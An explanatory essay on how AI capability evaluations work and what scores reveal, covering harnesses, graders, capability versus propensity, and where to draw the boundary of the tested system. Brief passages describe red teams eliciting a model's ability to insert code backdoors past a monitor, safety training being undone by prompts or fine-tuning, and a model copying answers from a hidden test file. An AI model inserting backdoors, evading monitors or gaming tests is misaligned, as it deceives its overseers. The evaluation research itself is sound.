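# What the outputs of an AI system reveal about its capabilities, and how evaluation choices shape this

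## Models, systems, outputs and tests

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most such tests today are of large language models, neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply to text. Companies test their models before release, and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, in several of its main provisions.

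A tester cannot observe an AI system's abilities directly and has to infer them from its outputs, which are mostly text and actions on a computer. The inference depends on choices the tester made beforehand about the wording of the task, the tools available, the number of tries and the marking. Testers do not yet make these choices uniformly. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026.

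### From a question to a score

Suppose a tester asks a language model to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the list is in order. If the list has an even number of entries, it has two middle values and the function should return their average, which careless code fails to do.

The tester first places the task inside a prompt template, a fixed text with instructions such as "reply with code only". A program called the tokenizer then splits the full prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an identifying number. The network therefore receives "median" as one or more numbers, without its spelling. It also receives nothing that the tester had in mind but did not write down. If the prompt does not mention even-length lists, for example, how the network handles them depends only on its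 training.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer updates using the lists for other tokens. These intermediate results are called activations. They can hold information that never appears in the text, and researchers can sometimes extract it by training a small classifier on them. Ordinary tests discard the activations. Researchers can also alter activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, but this requires access to the network's weights. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), that requirement has mostly confined such work to small models and narrow tasks.

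The last layer yields a score *z* for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The tester or the model's provider chooses the temperature, *T*. If one token's score exceeds another's by 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at *T* = 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at *T* = 0.5. The same network with the same prompt therefore produces steadier or more varied text depending on a number that training does not set. At this point, the network's many activations have been reduced to one list of probabilities for the next token.

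Software draws a token according to the network's odds, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the output is complete. The finished text does not record those odds. If a model would write a correct median function in three runs out of ten, a single run produces either a correct function or a faulty one, and the tester cannot work out the success rate from that result.

Many earlier evaluations stopped there and marked the text like a chatbot's reply, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Testers now often use a harness, which is software that gives the model prompts and tools, keeps notes, and calls the model repeatedly. For the median task, the harness might run the function on a short list, return the error message to the model and let it revise. Such loops can allow a model to finish a long task that it otherwise never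 would. But a long run can exceed the amount of text that the model can take in at once, so some harnesses condense the earlier steps, which loses detail. A tester who saves only the last version of the file also never sees the drafts that failed.

Next, a parser, usually a short program, extracts the part to be marked, such as the first block of code. It discards the surrounding text, including any warning that the function assumes an odd number of entries. It can also discard the correct answer. If the model shows a faulty version first and a corrected one below it, a parser that takes the first block will pass on the faulty one. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the format a test requires. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that the probabilities such a model assigns to the possible answers may still show the ability.

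The grader runs the function on a set of hidden lists and records a 1 if every result is right and a 0 otherwise. A function that fails only on even-length lists therefore gets the same score as a blank answer, and a correct function gets a 1 whether the model worked out the code or reproduced it from its training data. A person or another model grades outputs whose quality a program can't judge, such as essays. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same model family as the one under test, because models tend to favour output like their own.

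Finally, the tester averages the grades across all tasks. Two models that each score 50 out of 100 may have solved entirely different tasks, and the average counts hard and easy tasks equally. A tester who has kept the separate grades can recover some of this information. In its report AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks with a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and where the variation in the results comes from.

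### The thing under test and the record of it

The word "model" is often used too broadly in everyday speech. Strictly, it means the trained network alone, which is identified by its architecture (the layout of its layers) and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A "system" is the model together with whatever else the evaluator counts as part of the thing tested, often the harness, which some writers call a "scaffold". Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model, one that acts and responds to the effects of its actions, as the sum of a language model and a harness.

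The background conditions of a test are everything except the task and the thing tested, such as the wording of the prompt or the sampling temperature. What counts as a background condition is partly a matter of choice. Carro and colleagues include tools and token limits, whereas OpenAI lists tools and harness as parts of the tested system. Two reports can therefore describe the same experiment but attribute the result to different things.

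A budget is the limit on the tokens, attempts, time or money a system may use on a task. It can matter as much as the tools, because a model that has to answer immediately has no chance to find and fix its own mistakes.

Evaluators also differ in how much they can see. A pathway is a route by which information inside the model reaches the evaluator. The final answer is one pathway, and many published scores are based on it alone. Others include token probabilities, recorded activations, logged actions and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A transcript is the full record of one test run, including its intermediate steps. For the median task, the grade would be 1 whether the model tried its function on an even-length list before submitting it or copied the expected results from the file of hidden tests, but a transcript would show the difference.

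Elicitation is deliberate effort to make a model show the most it can do. It can range from writing a better prompt to spending weeks on tools and further training. Two testers who start from the same weights can publish very different scores if one sends a plain prompt and the other spends a month on the harness.

### Capability, performance and propensity

Performance is what a model or system did on a particular test under particular conditions. A capability is what it would reliably do under suitable conditions if its behaviour were directed at the task. The tester can look up a performance in the records, but a claim about capability goes beyond them because it concerns what the model or system would do. Philosophers have proposed formal accounts of what makes such a claim true.

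Linguists have drawn a similar distinction for sixty years. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence, so a linguist who treated every slip as part of the grammar would get the grammar wrong.

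Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that the distinction between competence and performance should also govern comparisons between people and machines. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Psychologists separate the two kinds of failure by removing the obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so the dropping may come from poor control of their hands. The same method can also provide evidence that a failure reflects a lack of competence. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American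 Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that the competence itself is missing.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the difference between performance and competence with two students. One passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. Because a critic might object that only people know things or get anxious, they define the terms for language models without those words. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A model that copies the expected results from the test file is like the student who cheats, and a model that writes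 a correct median function that the parser then drops is like the anxious student.

Competence in this sense is close to capability, but it refers to what goes on inside the system, while capability refers to what the system would do. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for systems that pass a test without the competence it is meant to measure, like a student who cheats. This is understandable, since inflated claims about AI are common, but it leads researchers to overlook systems that have the competence and still fail, like an anxious student. When the test concerns a dangerous ability, this oversight means that nobody prepares for something the system can do.

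A propensity is what a system tends to do when left to itself, as opposed to what it can do. For example, a model may be able to check its code on an even-length list but seldom do so unless the prompt requires it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities as well as capabilities.

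Propensities affect scores differently from abilities. In the usual statistical models of testing, more ability always means a better chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) instead gives each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale of tendency, and a system should succeed if its tendency falls between them. For example, an item might call for a level of risk aversion between −1 and +1 on a scale from −3 to +3 (the figures are invented). A reckless model and a timid one would then both fail it, however able they are. The study found that, among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. It also measured ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering like an expert without the necessary information. Accounting for this habit made a difference on question sets where half the questions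 have no answer in the accompanying passage. A low score on such a set may come from poor reading or from a readiness to answer when the passage contains no answer.

### Four scores for one model

Suppose the median function is now one of 100 coding tasks. The tasks and all the numbers that follow are invented. A tester asks a model for a single answer to each task, and 30 answers pass. The tester then adds tools that let the model run its code and read the error messages, and 45 pass. Next, the tester keeps the tools and allows ten attempts at each task, where one passing attempt is enough, and the model passes 60 tasks. Last, the tester fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of similar tasks, and it passes 70 tasks with the same tools and ten attempts.

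The score of 30 comes closest to measuring the capability of the network alone, though it still depended on a prompt, a temperature and a parser. A programmer who uses the model with tools would get results closer to the 45. The 60 is relevant to anyone who can easily check ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but it would mislead anyone who has to rely on the first. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so on the strict definition the 70 belongs to another model. But a little extra training may also bring out what the network could nearly do already, in which case the score seems partly due to the original model.

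OpenAI writes that capability is "often resource-dependent rather than a fixed quantity", which is a reason to report all four scores, each with its conditions, rather than choosing one. That is enough for a reader who wants to compare products. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to release also needs to know how many tasks it would solve with a better harness or a hundred attempts, which can't be determined from the four scores.

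## What it means to say that a model can do something

None of the four scores settles whether "This model can write working Python" is true. Philosophers have argued since the early twentieth century about what makes such a sentence true of a person. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts their answers to machine learning, starting with a crude definition and revising it to handle each counterexample. This approach doesn't need to assume that a model is an agent, since people also use "can" of things that aren't agents, as in "a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture."

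Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester shows him vases whose origin is known and checks his verdicts. Each vase is a query, and a correct verdict is the success condition. Success with Yuan dynasty vases would be evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. For two-digit addition, a query is a pair of numbers such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. Different prompts can contain the same query, as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" do. Harding and Sharadin use "model" in the strict sense, so they treat the prompt, tokenizer and sampling method as background conditions.

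### One answer is not enough

Asking a model for one sum is a quick but unreliable way to find out whether it can add, because the answer may be right by luck. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin to judge a single vase has an even chance of being right. Harding and Sharadin call this kind of test the naive protocol: choose one query, fix one set of background conditions, run the model, and conclude that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

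To illustrate the problem, they imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal odds, from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them (the figures are invented), UNIFORM begins its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right answer once in 50,000 runs, and it writes any given 100-token Python function about once in 10<sup>470</sup> runs. Because every token always has a nonzero chance of being picked, UNIFORM could write anything a real language model writes. A tester who happened to see it write a working function and followed the naive protocol would conclude that UNIFORM can program.

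A single failure is just as weak as evidence, as van Duijn and colleagues also point out. The natural solution is to ask many questions and require reliable success, but researchers include reliability in their definitions of capability in different ways. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a computing budget. The model has a stable capability if this probability is above a threshold δ. Success is practically impossible below a tiny value ε, and outcomes vary a good deal in between. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, and treats one failed item as an observation that still needs an explanation.

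These definitions can give different results. Suppose model A solves the same 70 of 100 sums every time and never solves the other 30, while model B solves each of the 100 sums in seven runs out of ten. Both average 70%, but if δ is 0.9, model A has a stable capability on 70 of the sums and model B on none. The reliability required also depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin note that a model producing hate speech in even a single situation may be a concern.

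### Conditions under which it works

A tester who asks many questions under one set of conditions can still confuse performance with capability. Dimming the lights may make a person perform worse, but it doesn't take away their skill. For language models, Harding and Sharadin list changes to the prompt, the sampling method and even the tokenization that raised scores without changing the weights.

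This leads to what they call the orthodox analysis: a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries. They suggest that most people who work in machine learning have this in mind when they say a model can do something.

Not everyone does, however. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages over prompts instead of looking for a good one. On its definition, a capability ψ is present in a model *M* if

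$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[m_\psi(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

where *m* is the score on question *q* with prompt *p*. The average also has to stay well above the baseline τ and survive small rewordings. If a model adds perfectly with one prompt in ten and fails with the other nine, its average is 10%, which may fall below the baseline, whereas on the orthodox analysis it can add. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting, or intervening on the model's activations, can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training.

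The orthodox analysis has a problem of its own, because reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin might label every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels, or because he is separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Either way, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. But if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, or if his rule of thumb worked on all vases, Harding and Sharadin would grant him the ability. A success is coincidental when the shortcut and the skill would give different answers in some possible case.

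They give two example prompts for language models. One reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The other tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 and then asks for the same sum. The model outputs 57 both times, which is correct, but it has only repeated the number it was given in the first case and picked one at random in the second.

The orthodox analysis requires reliability, so one lucky 57 would not satisfy it. But a prompting method can be any rule that turns a query into an input, and a tester could easily use one that works out each sum beforehand and writes the result into the prompt. A model that can only repeat numbers would then get every sum right. Since the orthodox analysis accepts any background conditions, it implies that this model can add. Real models also pass tests by repeating memorised answers, so the problem is not confined to contrived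 prompts.

### Adding an "if"

Harding and Sharadin solve this with an idea that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore: a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Their conditional analysis adds such an "if" to the orthodox one:

> A model M can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across the queries for X, M reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

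They call this "trying" for short but do not mean that the model has a will. They use the term to exclude outputs that some other activity explains better, such as repeating a number.

A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, and this provides a behavioural test. An output is directed at a task if it changes when the tester alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay at 57 when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model that outputs 57 because the prompt instructs it to will fail, because it still outputs 57 after 23 becomes 24. A model that picks a random number will probably fail when the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", because it is likely to pick a different number.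 The tester can also check whether a model is following the instruction by changing the 57 in it to 61. If the model now outputs 61, it was repeating the number it was given.

Testing a model by changing the prompt and checking whether its answer changes takes some care. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 leaves the sum at 57, so a model that adds correctly would look insensitive to the numbers. At a temperature above zero, the same prompt can also produce different answers, so the tester needs several runs to tell whether an answer changed because of the new wording or by chance.

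An output can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose a model doesn't carry the 1 and answers 52 for 27 + 35, when the sum is 62. It answers 53 when 27 becomes 28, and still answers 52 when the tester rewords the original question. By this test, the outputs are failed attempts at addition, because they change with the numbers but not with the wording.

### Two-digit addition under the protocol

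The conditional analysis and the test together yield a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as a query and as success, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn every query into an input and run the model on it.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail.
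5. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. If no such set exists, conclude that it lacks the capability.

Choosing the test in advance prevents a tester from discarding outputs merely because they are wrong.

Suppose a tester draws 200 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and tries four prompts on a base model, requiring 95% success among genuine attempts. The first prompt only asks for the sum. The second shows the model some solved sums before the question. The third does the same and also asks the model to write out its working. The fourth contains the correct answer and asks the model to repeat it. The results are invented.

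| Prompt | Correct outputs out of 200 | Outputs directed at adding | Success among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 90 | 120 | 75% |
| Solved sums | 135 | 180 | 75% |
| Solved sums and written working | 176 | 180 | 98% |
| Answer supplied | 200 | 0 | none to count |

Under the plain prompt the model often carries on with more questions, as if it were writing a worksheet, and step 4 removes those outputs. If none of the removed outputs is correct, the overall success rate is a product:

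$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

For the plain question, the share of attempts (0.60) times their accuracy (0.75) gives 0.45. The solved sums raise the share of attempts to 0.90 without changing their accuracy, and the written working then raises the accuracy. Harding and Sharadin likewise interpret examples in a prompt as helping to get the model to attempt the right task, and step-by-step reasoning as making its attempts more successful.

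Under the protocol, the verdict that the model can add two-digit numbers rests on its outputs for the prompt that asks for written working. The orthodox analysis gives the same verdict, but it would have done so even if the only evidence had been the prompt that supplies the answer. The protocol discards all 200 outputs from that prompt, because they stay the same when the tester changes the sum but not the supplied answer. Each output needs at least two further runs, one for each kind of change, so the protocol increases the total from 800 runs to at least 2,400.

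The distinction between attempts and successes also helps to explain the effects of safety training. Developers often train a model on people's preferences between its replies, which greatly reduces how much hate speech it produces, for example. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly makes the model attempt the harmful task less often, and does not change how likely an attempt is to succeed. Their reasons are that the training changes the weights relatively little, that a little further training undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. If they are right, the training changes the model's propensity to do the task but does not remove its capability.

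### Proving a capability and denying one

One good prompt was enough to show that the invented model can add, because the definition only requires that some suitable set of conditions exists. To deny the capability, a tester has to exclude every set. If *R*(*B*) means that the model reliably succeeds when it tries under conditions *B*, then

$$\neg\,\exists B\; R(B) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \forall B\; \neg R(B)$$

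If the tester had not thought to ask for written working, the best legitimate result would have been 75%, which is below the threshold, and the tester would have reported that the model can't add. This mistake is easy to make under the protocol because the tester tries only some sets of conditions in step 2, while a negative conclusion in step 5 covers all possible sets. Twenty prompts, five temperatures, four sets of tools and three budgets already make 1,200 combinations, and the number of possible prompts is unlimited. A negative result therefore shows only that the tester found no conditions that work, and concluding that the model lacks the capability requires further argument.

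A positive result is uncertain too, since even 200 correct answers out of 200 are compatible with an error rate of about 1.5%. The tester can shrink that margin by running more queries under the same conditions, but no number of failures under one set of conditions rules out success under another.

Narrower claims about what a model can do are easier to disprove. Harding and Sharadin let a tester ask what a model can do in a particular deployment, holding fixed whatever its users can't change there. Users of a chatbot may control only the prompt. If customers can only choose from a fixed menu of questions, a tester could try every item. A narrower claim can also be easier to prove. For example, Kevin may do perfectly good work for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has memorised.

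### Where the analysis runs into difficulty

A model's outputs may not show what its behaviour is directed at. The model that doesn't carry is bad at addition but perfect at adding digits column by column without carrying, and the second description predicts its outputs better. On a strict reading of "best explanation", the tester should then discard all of those outputs, which would leave no verdict on a model that plainly adds badly. The definition has this problem, but the behavioural test avoids it by checking only whether the output changes when it should. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour always leaves some doubt about which explanation is best.

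Two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on a task under all conditions. A table with 8,100 entries would answer every two-digit sum, and a tester could not distinguish it from a general method by changing the wording or using other two-digit numbers. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it can't handle new cases. But a complete table of two-digit sums leaves no new two-digit cases. It seems best to say that the table gives a model the capability to add two-digit numbers but not the capability to add in general, which a tester can show with three-digit numbers.

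Harding and Sharadin recommend looking inside the model when its behaviour is inconclusive. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it makes robust behaviour possible, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but is still using the map. Internal evidence of this kind could therefore show that a model's wrong answers come from genuine attempts.

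The behavioural test also needs changes to the input that don't matter to the task, and some tasks allow none. Harding and Sharadin give translation as an example, since any change to the input may change what the model ought to write. A tester could reword only the instruction, but most sentences have several good translations, and a model might switch between them while still doing the same thing. Similarly, two functions that compute a median can look quite different and return identical results, so the tester would have to run them and compare the results. For translations or essays, somebody has to judge whether two texts amount to the same answer, and the test can be no more reliable than that judgement.

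A model that never attempts the task raises a harder problem. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Step 4 would remove every output, leaving none for step 5. In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Read that way, the definition would imply that this model can produce hate speech, and that UNIFORM, which never tries anything, can do everything. The "if" must therefore concern what would happen if the model did try, which the discarded outputs can't show.

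Harding and Sharadin recognise the difficulty, which philosophers know from people who would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. One remedy is to require that the agent has a practically available action that would lead to success. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as the action. Perfect safety training would then remove the capability, which seems right. But what a model can do would depend partly on what it is likely to do, making the distinction between capability and propensity less clear.

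Capability is nearly as hard to judge when a model rarely attempts the tasks. If a model attempts five of 200 tasks and succeeds at all five, its success rate among attempts is 100%, but a model with a true rate of 55% would also succeed at all five about one time in twenty. The five tasks may also have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases and suggest that evidence from inside the model may be more useful.

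### Katzir's objection

The conditional analysis assumes that a model can have an ability that its outputs do not show. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this assumption for language models. Consider the sentence "The nurse the doctor the hospital hired trained left." Most readers lose track of who did what, but with more time they can work out that the hospital hired the doctor, who trained the nurse, who left. They know the grammar, but their limited working memory makes the sentence hard to follow. Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no such gap between knowledge and performance. He asked GPT-3.5 about a sentence of this kind, told it to think a bit longer, and got no better answer. In his view, a model misreads such a sentence because its knowledge is faulty.

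If Katzir is right, a failure is much stronger evidence than it would be under the conditional analysis, and there is little point in searching for better background conditions.

One reply is that a model may have knowledge that it can't report when asked. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what models know about language. One was to measure the probabilities that a model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the other was to ask the model which word is likely to come next. Across six models and four kinds of task, measuring the probabilities directly generally gave better or similar results. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence may lie in its probabilities and its performance in its replies to prompts, so a wrong reply is not conclusive evidence that the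 knowledge is missing. Some of Katzir's evidence came from prompting, as he had asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better English. Hu and Levy could not measure ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI gave no access to its token probabilities.

A more direct reply addresses Katzir's claim that extra time doesn't help. Millière and Rathkopf point to models that fail a problem when they must answer at once but solve it when they can write a longer reasoning trace. Katzir could answer that every token of the trace becomes new input, so the model isn't facing the same question. That answer doesn't work for an experimental model built by Geiping and colleagues, because it can process the same input repeatedly before it writes anything. One test sentence described someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. After a few internal passes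 the model preferred "jars", and after more passes it preferred "glow sticks", with the same weights and prompt.

In another example, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network learned a general method for solving new sums before its results on them showed this, because answers it had memorised earlier still interfered.

Katzir's view is still somewhat persuasive when the conditions are fixed. A network doesn't get tired or distracted, so its performance doesn't vary as a speaker's does, except through the random choice of tokens. But a claim about capability covers a range of conditions, and a network can succeed under some of them and fail under others without any change to its weights.

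### A number that bounds risk

People who evaluate dangerous capabilities often use a definition that avoids most of these questions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as a number that an evaluation produces and that sets an upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. It offers this practical definition in place of a precise way to separate skills from propensities.

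The measure might be the number of backdoors, or hidden security flaws, that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluators build a similar task, such as programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor watches for them. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then looks for prompts that make the model perform this task as well as possible. The evaluators use the results to estimate an upper limit on the number of backdoors in the real deployment.

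Whether a model succeeded by coincidence hardly matters for this purpose, because a backdoor it copied from its training data lets an attacker in just as well as one it devised. Reliability also matters less. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would not usually count as having the capability on the conditional analysis, but it would succeed about 1,000 times in a million attempts.

The number also depends on the evaluator in a way that a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense does not. Suppose one evaluator shows that a model will insert at most 12 backdoors a month, and another shows that it will insert at most five (the figures are invented). Both limits can be correct, and a limit of one million would then also be correct but too high to be useful.

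The two definitions require different kinds of evidence. If a model reliably inserts working backdoors under one set of conditions, it has the capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense. Under Redwood Research's definition, that result shows only that the bound can't be any lower. To establish the bound, evaluators have to argue that the model won't exceed it under any conditions that can arise in the deployment.

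Redwood Research avoids the need to try every prompt by having a red team stand in for the people who might misuse the model. The team has to be at least as capable as those people. A team of 100 full-time contractors may well be larger and more skilled than the terrorists who are likely to act alone, but it can't match the whole open-source community. The evaluators still have to defend the claim that their team searched at least as well as any attacker would.

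## What counts as the system being tested

Before a red team starts its search, somebody has to decide what it is attacking, such as a set of weights, a chatbot or an agent that can edit a company's code. Applying Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires the same decision, because the definition separates the model from its background conditions. Evaluators set the boundary of the system in at least five places, and the same score supports a different claim for each boundary.

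### Five boundaries, from narrow to wide

The narrowest boundary includes only the bare network, which takes in tokens and returns scores for the next one. Tests of it support claims about the weights, such as that they favour "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and these claims apply to every product that uses the same weights. But the network doesn't generate text by itself, so testing it alone can't show whether it would finish writing a median function. Harding and Sharadin also leave out the hardware, since people rarely claim that GPT-4 can do something only on particular chips.

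Adding a tokenizer and a sampling method to the network makes a text generator, which takes in text and returns text. Researchers often use "model" to mean this text generator, as when they report that a model passed 30 of 100 coding tasks. The result should hold for anyone who runs the same weights with the same prompts and settings. It doesn't cover anything a company adds before selling access.

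A chatbot adds a system prompt and safeguards to the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's first message. The safeguards may include filters that block some requests and replies. Tests of the chatbot support claims about what its users will get, but not about what the same weights would do without the safeguards. If a filter blocks 40 replies out of 100, a tester who sees only the chatbot can't tell how many of the 40 were correct. The provider may not disclose that a filter exists.

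An agent adds a harness and tools to a model. If a tester gives the agent a broken program and gets back a working one, that is evidence that the agent as a whole can repair programs of that kind. The result doesn't show which part was responsible for the repair, or whether the model would do as well in another harness.

The widest boundary includes other agents or a human user. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model, and the second may be true when the first is false. A test of the combined system supports only the second kind of claim, and the result may change with a different user.

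A test with several turns of conversation does not necessarily include the user in the system being tested. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) call a test interactive only if the system's earlier actions affect what it encounters next, and if that dependence matters to the result. A dialogue with prompts the tester wrote in advance does not qualify, however long it is. They recommend interactive tests when interaction is part of the ability being tested, such as clarifying a vague request, and warn against making every evaluation an expensive simulation.

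### Two ways to fix the boundary

Under Harding and Sharadin's fixed-point rule, it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of the model. This is why they leave out the prompt, which testers constantly change. The tokenizer is usually fixed, because developers train a network with one tokenizer and normally keep it, but Mirchandani and colleagues got better results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the text was split into tokens.

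They think it also follows that a complicated harness that chains many calls to a language model is best treated as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model. If "model" strictly means the trained network, though, the harness creates a new system that contains the same model.

The rule fits how researchers already work, but it makes the boundary depend on their habits. If every laboratory adopted the same harness, that harness would become part of the model even though nobody had changed the weights. It would stop being part of the model as soon as one tester tried a different harness. Harding and Sharadin accept that the choice is largely a matter of convention and usefulness. That works for comparing results within a research field, but a contract or a law needs a boundary that doesn't move when testers change their methods.

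A stricter approach is to specify everything. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, define the system under test as a list of eight items:

$$S = \langle m, r, p, e, \Omega, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, H \rangle$$

Here *m* is the model and *r* is the serving route, the provider whose computers run it. The numerical precision *p* is how exactly those computers store and process numbers, and *e* is the setting for how much the model reasons. Ω stands for the limits on text, images and tool calls, 𝒯 for the tools, 𝒞 for the required output format and *H* for the harness. Changing any item makes a different system, so two systems that differ only in their serving route need separate scores.

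The company behind this definition, Iterate.ai, tested the same weights with two providers on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and databases, and got scores of 26.12 and 62.25. A later check found that the first provider rejected requests with 13 images because its limit was four. The second cut off replies at 32,768 tokens, although it advertised a maximum eight times as high. The company ran the test only once with each provider, so chance may explain some of the gap, and it keeps the tasks secret, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Still, the image limit alone shows how a tester could blame a model for failing on a request it never received.

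Stenstrom and colleagues add that outsiders can't obtain a score for a closed model alone, because they never control its route, precision and limits together. This is a good reason to attribute such scores to systems. Their definition is less helpful to someone who wants to predict the effect of changing providers, since it rules out carrying the old score over at all. They also had trouble meeting their own standard. One provider's terms prohibit benchmarking, so they withheld its name, and that entry in their results is not fully identified.

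Carro and colleagues suggest a more flexible way of reporting, with two lists. The first identifies the system by its architecture, version and any fine-tuning. The second gives the background conditions, including whether the tester used a raw programming interface or an assistant. A reader who defines the system differently can move an item from one list to the other.

### Arguments for testing the whole and for testing the part

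Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, favour testing whole systems. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, compares AI systems with people on ten mental faculties such as memory and reasoning. It is meant to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They argue that isolating the core model is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They also argue that a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to what a product with tools can do. They point out that psychologists test the whole person, even though the human brain has modules too.

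They admit that this approach has awkward results. How intelligent a tester judges a model to be will depend on its harness, which is like concluding that people become more intelligent when they are given a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures only how well it searches.

Burnell and colleagues recommend at least giving the people in the comparison the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory, since both sides can now look up the answers. The tester has to either switch off the search tool or stop saying the test measures memory. The comparison with the brain is also limited, because people bring their whole brain to every test, whereas a company can sell the same model with or without a search tool. The case for including a tool is strongest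 when it is built in and no user can remove it, which is also when the fixed-point rule would include it.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, defends the narrower unit, the model itself. He describes a model that does well on retrieval tasks when it can consult a database but often invents answers when it can't. Its score, he writes, "was measuring the database, not the model". He asks whether each such support extends the model's abilities or merely substitutes for a missing one.

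Whether a tool substitutes for an ability or extends it depends on which ability the tester has in mind. A database of court decisions substitutes for remembering them, but it may also extend the model's ability to write a legal argument, since the model still has to pick the relevant cases and apply them.

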